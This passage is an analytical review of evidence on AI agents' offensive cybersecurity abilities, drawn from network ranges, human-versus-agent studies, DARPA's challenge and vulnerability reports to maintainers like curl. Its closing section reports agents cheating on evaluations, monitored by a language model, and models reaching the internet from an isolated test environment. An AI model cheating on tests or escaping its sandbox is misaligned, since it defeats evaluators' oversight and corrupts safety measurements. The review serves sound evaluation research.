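The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding. That probably raised the success rate a good deal, because the agent lost only time when an attempt failed and could then try again. As the earlier calculation showed, such retries make a large difference in a long chain of steps. Defenders who noticed a failed attempt could have prevented retries by shutting the agent out, and they would have had many hours to notice one. AISI accepts that the test can't show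 whether the models would avoid detection, keep their access or cause real damage on a live network.

A misconfiguration also made the task easier. The models had no login credentials, but they started with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, like an attacker who already has a foothold. The runs are therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking in from outside. The extra access can't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting from a foothold separately.

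The lack of internet access probably put the agents at a disadvantage. A real attacker can look up documentation and download tools, while the Astra models could use only what they already had or could build. The restriction also makes their successes more convincing, because no agent could search for a published solution during a run.

Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. This gives an agent fewer ways in but also less to search, so the overall effect on difficulty is unclear.

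AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of what the models can do, since a better scaffold or internet access might well reveal more ability. But the success rate isn't a floor for attacks on real companies, because the missing defenders and the extra access both made success more likely.

### Reliability across model generations

Newer models tend to be more reliable on other tasks too. McFadyen and colleagues compared successive models on six benchmarks, including AISI's security puzzles but not The Last Ones. For each model, they took the tasks it had solved in at least two separate runs and measured how often it solved them. Newer models solved such tasks more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench. On the security puzzles, consistency improved mainly on the harder tasks, and newer models also used fewer output tokens per solution.

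This method makes agents look somewhat more reliable than they are, because it counts only puzzles within reach, meaning those the model solved in at least two of five runs (40%). If a model's true success rate on a puzzle is 20%, it has about a one-in-four chance of solving it at least twice. The puzzle is then counted at 40% or higher, and otherwise it is left out. The trend across generations is probably still real, because newer models have more hard puzzles within reach, which should lower their average.

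AISI nevertheless reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks. Some of these reversals may be due to chance. If two models each have a 50% chance of solving a task and get five runs each, the newer one will score lower 38% of the time. How many of the reversals are real depends on how AISI chose and repeated the tasks in its analysis, which it describes as forthcoming. A security team that depends on an agent for one job should therefore test a newer model on that job before switching, even if the newer model's average score is higher.

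### One network solved every time, a varied suite solved unevenly

In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on single tasks in network attack simulation and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on evasion, which means avoiding detection or defences. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same on evasion, at 51%. The low evasion score is consistent with GPT-6 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy, where no security team was looking for it, but it is a reason to expect a lower success rate on a network with active defenders.

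Sol did much better on single tasks than on a long attack, averaging 94% on Irregular's network tasks but never solving Zero Energy. An agent that gets 94% of steps right and can't retry would finish a 32-step attack only 14% of the time, so accumulated errors might account for much of the failure. Sol may instead have met one obstacle it could not get past, which would be more likely if its runs all stopped at the same point rather than at many different ones.

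Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This does not necessarily contradict AISI's result, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Zero Energy follows many standard defensive practices, but its misconfiguration left it more exposed than its designers intended.

Results on earlier benchmarks also varied by kind of task. He and colleagues review PentestEval, a 2025 set of 346 tasks that each cover one stage of a penetration test. Agents averaged 0.41 out of 1 and did worst at deciding what to do next. In another 2025 benchmark, PACEbench, every agent scored zero on the tasks where a firewall filtered requests to a website. He and colleagues still list attacks with many stages as an open problem. The Zero Energy results make that judgement out of date for the best models, at least on a network where no security team is responding, but they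 don't show that performance has stopped varying by kind of task.

Repeated runs on one network and single runs on many networks measure different things. An agent could average 50% across many networks by succeeding half the time on each one, or by always succeeding on half of them and never on the rest. On a randomly chosen network, the first kind of agent would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of succeeding in all 12 of 12 runs, while the second would have a 1 in 2 chance. The Zero Energy result therefore almost rules out the first kind but is compatible with the second. Real agents seem closer to the second, since repeated runs on the same task usually ended the same way in METR's data.

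Counted by network, GPT-6.2 Astra's result on Zero Energy is one success out of one. If Zero Energy were a random sample from some population of networks, the 95% interval for the share the model can solve would run from 2.5% to 100%. The true share is unlikely to be near the bottom of that range, because AISI designed Zero Energy to be hard and many real networks are probably easier. But that conclusion depends on judging how Zero Energy compares with other networks.

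Running an agent once on each of 12 networks would give far better evidence of how widely its ability applies than running it 12 times on one. Evaluators repeat runs instead because 12 runs cost about $2,000 at the median price, while one new network took AISI five months to build. They could compromise by making variants of an existing range with different layouts, flaws and starting points. AISI's plan for two starting points is a small step in that direction, although variants of one network would still have more in common than the networks of 12 unrelated companies.

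## Agents compared with human professionals

To compare agents with skilled professionals, researchers have to give both the same target and the same amount of time. Twelve successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy don't show how a skilled person would have done on that network. The most detailed study comparing people and agents used a live network that nobody had built or altered for a test.

### Ten professionals on a university network

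Lin and colleagues hired ten security professionals to look for flaws in the computer science networks of a large research university, which included about 8,000 machines. Seven had previously discovered flaws, later published, in software with thousands of users or more. Each professional received $2,000, an account with a student's permissions and four days of access, and agreed to work for at least ten hours. The agents worked from the same kind of virtual machine as the professionals.

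Each valid finding earned 1 to 8 points for severity, plus points for how hard the flaw was to detect and exploit. Participants who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it lost most of the points for difficulty. False reports earned nothing but carried no penalty.

| Participant | Time worked | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | about 10 hours | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 10 hours scored | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
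| Second-best professional | about 10 hours | 8 of 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 10 hours scored | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | under 20 minutes | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | about 10 hours | 3 of 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | under 2 hours | 4 of 7 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | under 2 hours | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS, the researchers' own scaffold, came second when it switched between several models as supervisor and used Claude Sonnet 4 for its helper agents. With GPT-5 in every role, it beat five of the ten professionals.

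ARTEMIS finished second, 5.2 points ahead of the next professional. A critical finding is worth at least 8 points, so missing one would have dropped it to third or fourth. Its high ranking depends little on the scoring formula, since it also came second on severity alone and third on both difficulty and the number of valid findings. These results come from a single run.

The professionals were more accurate. Of their 71 reports, 69 were valid (97%), and one of the other two was a duplicate. ARTEMIS has a module that tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it, but only 82% of its reports were valid in its better configuration and 55% in the other. In one case, ARTEMIS tried a default password and the server sent it back to the login page. ARTEMIS reported that the password had worked because the server had answered normally. A person looking at the screen would have seen the login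 page at once. A client who gets 11 reports, several of which may be wrong, has to check all of them.

The paper's summary compares an agent at $18 an hour with a professional at $60. But the $18 agent is the GPT-5 configuration, and only 55% of its findings were valid. The agent that came second cost $59 an hour. Over ten hours, that works out to about $30 per valid finding for the cheaper agent and $66 for the other. Ten professionals at $60 an hour would have cost about $87 per valid finding, but the $60 comes from an average salary. The study paid roughly $200 an hour, which gives $290. The agents were probably cheaper either way, but their figures exclude the cost of checking reports and of the researcher who watched every session, ready to stop it.

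Codex and CyAgent used only a fraction of the time allowed because they declared the job finished. ARTEMIS would have done so too, but when it declares the job finished, its scaffold ends only the current session, summarises the work, clears the memory and starts again. This kept both ARTEMIS configurations going for 16 hours, of which the researchers scored the first ten. The extra time helped less than one might expect. With GPT-5, Codex found four valid flaws in under 20 minutes, and ARTEMIS found six in ten hours. ARTEMIS scored nearly twice as much for difficulty but only slightly more for severity. The researchers did not restart Codex, so it is unknown what else it would have found.

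A ranking also doesn't show how much the findings differed. Together the professionals found 49 separate flaws, most of which only one or two people noticed, and no individual found more than 13. Eight of the ten found a way to control Windows machines through a web page, which ARTEMIS missed because it works through text commands and struggles with graphical interfaces. Both ARTEMIS configurations got into an old server that no professional did, because modern browsers wouldn't load its pages over outdated encryption. Outranking nine individuals is therefore some way short of replacing a team, but adding the agent to a team would have produced a finding that the professionals missed.

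### Did the puzzle scores predict the network results?

Lin and colleagues' paper contains a very small test of criterion validity, since three of its agents have both a Cybench score and a score on the live network:

| Agent | Cybench | Live network |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 |

Within CyAgent, GPT-5 did much better than Sonnet 4 on the puzzles but slightly worse on the network. That reversal may be chance, since both models found four valid flaws. The gap between the two scaffolds running GPT-5 is harder to attribute to chance, though it also comes from only one run of each. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to better planning, because ARTEMIS adds no security knowledge to the model.

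The choice of scaffold can affect puzzle scores, provided the puzzles need something the scaffolds handle differently. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran four scaffolds on 17 puzzles written for a new university contest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 12 in a commercial security assistant and 11 in Claude Code, but only 3 in the Cybench scaffold. The higher-scoring scaffolds let the model install tools and use the terminal freely, whereas the Cybench scaffold limited it to a fixed set of tools.

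### People with AI help, and agents working alone

Some researchers instead measure how much AI helps a person, an effect they call uplift. Uplift is the success rate of people with AI minus that of similar people without it.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. UK AISI commissioned the trial from the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 novices and technically skilled people attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish. Half had access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI, and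 the differences were mostly not statistically significant. The models also refused requests from half of the AI users.

A few months later, RAND gave the same challenges to agents. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people had been given eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts with no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

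Sperisen and colleagues point out that the targets were passive, with no defenders to notice or respond. One model also used progress that another had left on a target, so not every attempt was a fresh start. Solving each challenge once also doesn't show how often an agent would succeed. The result does show that by April 2026 an agent could solve challenges that nearly all the participants had failed. RAND goes further, calling it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. That is plausible for neglected systems with well-known flaws, but the experiment didn't test any real ones.

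Between the RAND studies, the models got better and also started working as agents instead of answering questions in a chat. Tang and colleagues come closer to separating the effects of these changes, because people and agents in their contest had the same three Claude models. The people, mostly undergraduates, had 24 hours and a chat assistant. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points for about $95 and would have come second.

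That agent had up to three attempts per puzzle, with a bigger budget each time. Tang and colleagues report that it ran for about four hours, but their averages for each type of puzzle add up to nearly 15 hours, so the lower figure probably omits much of the time it spent on puzzles it never solved. Either total would have fitted within the length of the contest.

The people got much less out of the same models because a person using a chat has to describe the problem, decide what to paste in, try out the suggestions and notice when something has gone wrong. An agent writes its own prompts and sees every error message. Tang and colleagues read 2,299 messages and found that vague prompts and missing context were often the main obstacle. Some novices kept regenerating answers in the hope of a good one, which worked 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices' requests overall.

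Suppose a novice solves 10% of tasks alone and an agent solves 80% (invented numbers). A novice who handed every task to the agent would gain 70 percentage points. If a trial finds a gain of only 5 points, it has measured how people use a chat assistant, and the result can change as soon as they switch to an agent. A small gain is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe to release.

A person can also help a stuck agent a lot. After the contest, the developers of the best agent went back to the five puzzles it had failed and gave it occasional help. In one, the agent had wasted its budget trying to open a graphical program on a machine without a display, until a person told it to study the code instead. With this help, the agent solved two more puzzles, which would have been enough for first place. The new rank means little because the developers were experts who already knew where the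 agent had failed. But the result suggests that brief advice from a skilled person can help more than a novice's constant involvement.

### Competitions between agents and human teams

Competitors have more reason to try hard than participants paid a flat rate, and their puzzles are usually new. Results from the past year vary widely by type of contest.

Agents have done worst at defending networks. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), originally a New York Times report, describes the American collegiate cyber defence final in April. Ten teams of eight students and one team of up to 32 Anthropic agents spent two days protecting networks from professional attackers. The agents came seventh of the 11 teams. The conditions weren't quite equal, because the two attackers assigned to the agents' network relied heavily on Claude, while other attackers targeted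 the students' networks.

In July, an autonomous agent entered the two-day final of Codegate, a major international contest in Seoul. The Korea Times (2026) describes it as a special guest, developed with the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. It placed 18th in the general division, according to a Korean report by 유 (2026), *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*. The same report attributes the winners' success to combining several AI models, so the agent lost to people who also used AI.

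The largest comparison is NeuroGrid, a 72-hour, 36-challenge contest that the training company Hack The Box held in November 2025. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* counts 958 human-only teams and 120 teams that used agents under human oversight. The AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate, but much of that gap reflects who took part, since more than half of the human-only teams solved nothing. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was 1.69, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, although the leading AI teams worked three to four times faster.

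At BSidesSF 2026, an AI system from Veria Labs solved all 52 challenges and came first among 688 teams. However, 16 teams had the maximum score (Shapira, 2026, *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*), so the contest can't show which of them is best.

In these results, agents from late 2025 and early 2026 matched strong human teams on puzzles but did worse than good students at defence. The results don't include the Astra models.

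### What makes a comparison fair

An agent can do more work than a person in the same number of hours by running several helper agents at once. ARTEMIS had an average of 2.8 running at a time and sometimes eight, so its ten hours contained about 28 hours of agents' work. Clock time is the right measure for a client waiting for a report, but a poor one for comparing skill. An agent's rank also depends on when it is measured. The developers of CAI, an agent from Alias Robotics, report in *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) that it peaked at 22nd place in Hack The Box's 2025 Cyber Apocalypse contest. Shapira gives its rank as 859th, with 20 of 62 challenges solved. A fast agent can lead early and then run out of challenges it can solve.

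Human times can be misleading as well. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI was 11 times faster than people across 54 challenges and 156 times cheaper. But in their data, people needed nearly ten days in total for the "very easy" challenges and about three hours for the "insane" ones. The ten days probably include long periods when nobody was working on the challenges. Without the very easy group, CAI was about 4 times faster and 54 times cheaper. It was slightly slower than people on the two hardest groups.

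Equal access is difficult to arrange on a live network. The best professional in the university study had scouted the public part of the network before the timed test began. Lin and colleagues write that they designed a second version of their scaffold after analysing how one of the professionals had approached the same network. If the ranked runs used that version, ARTEMIS benefited from a competitor's work. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. This made the work easier for everyone but may have helped a noisy agent more than a careful person.

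Flat pay affects people's motivation but has no effect on agents. A professional who earns $2,000 whether they report three findings or thirteen has little reason to keep going when the work gets dull. Paying per valid finding would probably have raised the human scores, though it might also have led to more reports of doubtful findings.

ARTEMIS's developers also chose the scoring rule, which departed from normal practice by rewarding complex attacks over easy ones. The separate rankings show that this hardly affected where ARTEMIS finished. The lack of a penalty for false reports matters more. If the rule had deducted 5 points for each invalid or duplicate report, the better ARTEMIS configuration would have dropped from second place to fourth, and the GPT-5 configuration from seventh to tenth, among the people and ARTEMIS runs. The paper's appendix also lists findings from another run,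 labelled A0, that isn't in the ranking.

The ten professionals' scores ranged from 25 to 111, which shows how much people differ, but ten is too few to place an agent precisely among them. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small for statistical tests. Running the agents more times would have been the cheapest improvement, at $300 to $950 per run.

People who work without AI are also getting harder to find. Help Net Security reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark for company teams had an agent. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* describes participants in a 2026 student contest who ran agents against the competition's systems, some of whom were disqualified. One solution is to ban language models and hold the final in person, as EPFL (2026) did with its LakeCTF contest. For a company choosing between an agent and a security firm, though,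 professionals with their usual AI tools are the more relevant baseline.

These comparisons go out of date quickly because agents are improving much faster than people. Lin and colleagues used models from 2025, and *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how much the newest models have improved since. Second place therefore probably understates what a current agent could do on such a network. Nobody can check this by repeating the experiment exactly, because the university has repaired the flaws.

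## Results on real software and in working security teams

The university repaired the flaws because it had a network to protect, and system owners want security tests to lead to repairs. A program can confirm that an agent crashed some software, but the people responsible for that software decide whether the crash matters. During 2025 and 2026, agents gave them thousands of findings to judge. Most of the recent findings describe real defects, but the maintainers of open-source software often don't consider them security flaws, and have so far repaired about one in eight of those that Anthropic reported.

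### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, falls between a benchmark and field use. In the final in summer 2025, automated systems from seven teams had to find and repair flaws in real open-source programs without human help. The organisers planted 63 flaws. Most resembled old flaws but were new, so models could not have memorised the answers to them.

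*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the results, reports that each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for model use, and that the final lasted about 143 hours. The winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025), lists limits of 6 or 12 hours per task and no internet access except to approved models and the resources needed to build the systems. Patches earned more points than proofs of a flaw, and inaccurate submissions lowered a team's score.

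The systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). These totals combine all seven teams' results, counting a flaw as found if any one system found it, so a single system would probably find and patch fewer.

DARPA also reports a cost of about $152 per task, which it compares with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reported flaws, of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. That comparison understates the systems' cost per flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a successful task as a proof, a patch, a verdict on an alert or a bundle linking these, and puts total spending at $359,000, enough for about 2,360 successes at $152 each. Even if all seven teams had proved, patched and bundled every known flaw and judged every alert, there would have been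 fewer than 2,000 distinct successes, so the count probably includes duplicates. Dividing the spending by the number of different flaws patched gives about $6,500 per flaw. One team working alone would probably have spent less per flaw, because the seven often repeated each other's work.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18 of these and 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, with patches for 12. By the later count, the systems patched 48% of the real flaws they found, compared with 80% of the planted ones they found. The samples are small, but the planted flaws may have been easier to repair. Nobody knows how many real flaws the systems missed in the 54 million lines of code.

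Spending limits mattered less than reliability. No team used up either allowance, and together they spent less than 40% of the money available. One system's main scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. Two others stopped scoring partway through, probably because one large program needed about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues found that fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, could trigger 34 of the 63 planted flaws without a language model. They conclude that a system applying such basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

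Some systems also ran into limits that their designers had set. The winning system had a limit of 30 minutes per flaw so that it could handle dozens at once. On one large program, building the software took most of that time, and the system failed to patch a flaw that one of its agents could repair in the laboratory. A benchmark that supplies a prepared program would not have revealed this problem.

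After the final, DARPA offered $1.4 million in prizes to teams that used their systems on important software and worked with its maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects by March 2026. This shows the systems could be useful outside the competition, though the teams chose the projects and could help their systems.

### Reports from AI laboratories

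In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to search their own software. Anthropic also used its models to scan open-source projects. Its public dashboard for this work, last updated on 2 November, gives these totals:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
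| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid. This rate doesn't apply to the 31,590 findings they hadn't reviewed, because Anthropic (2026) prioritizes those that look most serious. "Valid" findings also include flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the code.

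The models tend to overrate severity. By May, outside reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% valid but agreed with the rating for only 62.4%, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Maintainers seem to be stricter still. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Maintainers usually rate a finding only when they publish an advisory, so this comparison leaves out many findings that they considered too minor to announce.

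Human review takes most of the effort. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. Anthropic says this step limits how fast it can disclose flaws, and some maintainers have asked it to slow down. By November the firms had confirmed about 4,100 more findings than Anthropic had reported after review. Some were duplicates, but many had yet to be handled.

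Few of the reported flaws have patches. A message archived by Openwall (2026) quotes the dashboard from 22 May, when maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. By November the share was 12%. Most of the findings had therefore not yet made any software safer. The low share doesn't mean that the reports were wrong, since patches take time and maintainers sometimes release them without telling anybody.

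In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking for trust. Anthropic's ledger partly answers this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so that outsiders can later check the details against it. Garrity, who works for the security vendor VulnCheck, found that the ledger listed 202 repaired flaws when the dashboard showed 421, and that withdrawn or duplicate entries outnumbered repaired ones. He takes this as a reason to doubt the rate of valid findings, but it is a weak reason, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that editing a finding's details can also produce a withdrawn entry. But he was right that the totals needed checking. In November Anthropic lowered three of them, mainly because many reported findings were duplicates.

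OpenAI reports a similar result for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, where it says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 security issues. Fadilpašić (2026) adds that people were publicly discussing a third of these flaws, which made finding them less valuable, although a patch could still help.

Among organisations that both used a model to find flaws and had to fix them, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had the best result. Using Mythos Preview, its developers found and fixed 271 previously unknown flaws in Firefox 150, some up to 20 years old, according to The Decoder. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that only months earlier, AI-written reports were known mostly as "unwanted slop". Part of the change came from the scaffold, in which agents now build and run a test case for each suspected flaw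 and discard those they can't reproduce before a developer has to read about them.

### What maintainers received

The developers of curl, a data-transfer program with an estimated 30 billion installations, have kept the most detailed public record of AI-written bug reports. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the project received so many junk submissions that it closed its bug bounty on 1 February 2026. Stenberg also said that, even then, language models sometimes found flaws other tools had missed (Brockmeier, *Open source security in spite of AI*, 2026).

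Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and related posts that the invented reports have almost stopped since spring 2026, although every recent report involved AI to some extent. Newer models and better scaffolds are the likely cause. Closing the bounty may also have helped, because people no longer had a reason to submit junk in the hope of a quick payment. That can't be the whole explanation, since maintainers of Firefox, git, Django and other projects describe the same trend, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of Stenberg's post.

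curl has also published its verdicts on two scans with Anthropic's models. In May, somebody with access to Mythos Preview scanned the code and sent the project a report, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *curl up 2026 summary* and earlier posts. In November the project received its first results from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service for important open-source projects. The curl team sorted the claimed security flaws as follows:

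| Scan | Claimed | Accepted as security flaws | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS-Scanner, November | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

In the November scan, 41 of the 45 findings (91%) described a real problem, but the team considered only five (11%) to be security flaws. The 91% is close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard. Even when most findings are valid, few may matter to the maintainer. One of the four invalid reports suggested a change that would have introduced the flaw the report warned about.

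curl is a hard case for any scanner, because its developers and several AI tools had already searched the code heavily. The team had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity flaw. OSS-Scanner itself rated 44 of the 45 findings as low, so it did not present them as emergencies. The proportions could be quite different for a neglected project.

Better reports have not reduced the work. With 11% of reports accepted, the curl team assesses nine for each security flaw it confirms, and plausible reports take longer to assess than obvious nonsense. In May, the team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. It refused all vulnerability reports in July so that its members could rest. Since 26 October it has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public, hoping that other people will share the work.

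The reports still lead to important fixes. By November, the curl project had confirmed 81 security flaws in 2026. Its October release fixed 22, including the first rated high severity since 2023 (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Stenberg rejects the advice to ignore AI-written reports because doing so would leave such flaws in place.

Linux kernel developers have the same problem on a larger scale. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes maintainers who are "completely overwhelmed". The project has now changed its reporting rules (Pogorelec, 2026, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*). Flaws found with AI go straight into the public process because so many people find the same ones that secrecy only delays the repair, according to *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra,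 2026). AI may also reduce some of the work it has created. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* describes one part of the kernel that received more AI-written fixes than bug reports.

### Routine work inside organisations

Organisations that use agents for routine penetration tests or incident investigations rarely publish error rates. Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare's team considers the false-positive rate better than that of human testers, but gives no figure for either. The university study published the agents' rates of invalid reports, but it was an experiment with 2025 models.

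The evidence on investigation is thinner. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, but we can't tell from one success how many legitimate payments the model flagged or how many frauds it missed. A bank could estimate the missed frauds by having people recheck a random sample of the payments the model had passed. If they found 2 frauds in 1,000 payments, the bank could estimate that the model misses about 20 in every 10,000 it passes, with a wide margin of error because the count is so small.

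Companies seem able to act on findings faster than volunteers. Anthropic says that in the three weeks after it launched a scanning product for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. By about the same date, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws reported to them. The businesses were repairing their own code and didn't need to coordinate with outsiders. The figure includes no severity ratings, so most of the 2,100 flaws may have been minor.

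### What agents missed, and what the work cost

Field results mostly count successes because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in real software, but later discoveries provide a partial list. In late May, Stenberg expected curl's next release to bring its published flaws for the year to 30. By November, the team had confirmed 81. The Mythos Preview scan in May therefore missed dozens of flaws, unless curl's developers introduced most of the other 50 or so after the scan.

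The overlap between two searches gives another estimate of how many flaws were missed. In an invented example, one agent finds 40 flaws in a program, a second finds 30, and 10 are the same. The first agent found a third of the flaws that the second found. If it also found a third of all the flaws, there are about 120, and the two agents together missed half of them. This assumes that the searches are independent, but agents built on similar models tend to find the same flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The duplicate reports that annoy kernel maintainers therefore don't prove that few flaws remain.

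Unsuccessful scans are also easy to overlook. By May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported flaws to 281 of them. Some of the rest had findings waiting for review, and the model may have found nothing in others, but the published totals don't separate the two groups.

The AI Cyber Challenge is unusual in publishing what the systems spent. Anthropic's dashboard doesn't report tokens, hours or dollars, and Stenberg doesn't think the company officially says which model OSS-Scanner uses. Without spending figures, nobody can calculate the cost per success or tell whether a better result came from a better model or a longer search. That cost should also include the maintainers' unpaid hours.

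### Do benchmark scores predict useful work?

Benchmark rankings have at least matched the direction of results on real software. Mythos Preview led the benchmarks of its time, and Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws with it in Firefox 150 as with Claude Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148. It is hard to tell how much of that increase came from the model, because Mozilla was also improving its scaffold and may have searched for longer. In curl, by contrast, Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier tools. But those tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, so Mythos Preview was searching code with the easier bugs already removed.

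Neither case is a controlled test of whether benchmark scores predict real-world results, because the models searched different versions of the code. But the evidence does support treating success on tests such as CyberGym, where an agent has to trigger a crash, as a reasonable sign that a model can find real defects. It is a much weaker sign that those defects matter. Many of the 36 findings that curl classed as ordinary bugs might have earned full marks on a test that requires only a working demonstration.

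Benchmarks also leave out much of the work around a finding. The agent usually gets software that already builds, whereas several systems in DARPA's final failed because of build and storage problems. The agent also doesn't have to check whether someone else has reported the flaw, judge its severity or explain it briefly. Stenberg complains that AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines even for simple bugs. A benchmark could score all of these tasks, though severity would need human judges.

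Evaluators could use maintainers' records to build a better test. They could give an agent the May 2026 version of curl, a fixed budget and no internet access, then check how many of the later-confirmed flaws it finds. The model's training data would have to end before curl published those flaws. The test would use real flaws that maintainers consider important and record misses as well as successes. It would not cover flaws that nobody has found yet.

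## Audits and incidents that call scores into question

The proposed curl test would have to exclude published answers, because an agent that can look up or remember a flaw doesn't need to find it. Leaked answers are one of several things that can make a score too high, but a score can also be too low, most obviously when a model refuses to do the work. During 2026, researchers documented both kinds of error, and AISI paused its riskiest tests after an agent acted against real people.

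### Tests that are easier to break than to solve

An agent that is good at finding weaknesses may find them in the software that runs the test. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore argue that a test environment must be more secure than the target inside it. If the target is a well-checked cryptographic library on an ordinary Linux machine, getting access to the test's answers may be easier than finding a flaw in the library.

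One audit encouraged agents to exploit the tests themselves, and they reached a 100% exploitation rate on some benchmarks, including SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. This shows how weak the tests were. It gives little evidence of how often an ordinary security score is wrong, because the agents were encouraged to cheat and those two benchmarks mainly cover programming and command-line work.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers security tasks on which nobody had asked the agents to cheat. AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that goes outside the task's scope or breaks its rules. A language model read the full record of what the agent wrote and did in each run and flagged any cheating. Every model tried to cheat in some runs. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), according to The Decoder's *Every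 frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not cheat more often.

These are attempts at cheating, which did not necessarily succeed. AISI's staff also read transcripts by hand before publishing results, and to their knowledge, no published success came from cheating. Without that review, cheating could have added up to 14 percentage points to GPT-5.4's success rate, if every flagged attempt had worked on a task the model would otherwise have failed. The true maximum is somewhat higher because the monitoring model misses some attempts.

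In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a security benchmark called ExploitGym reached the internet from an isolated research environment. They identified Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, as a likely source of information about the benchmark, according to Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization*.

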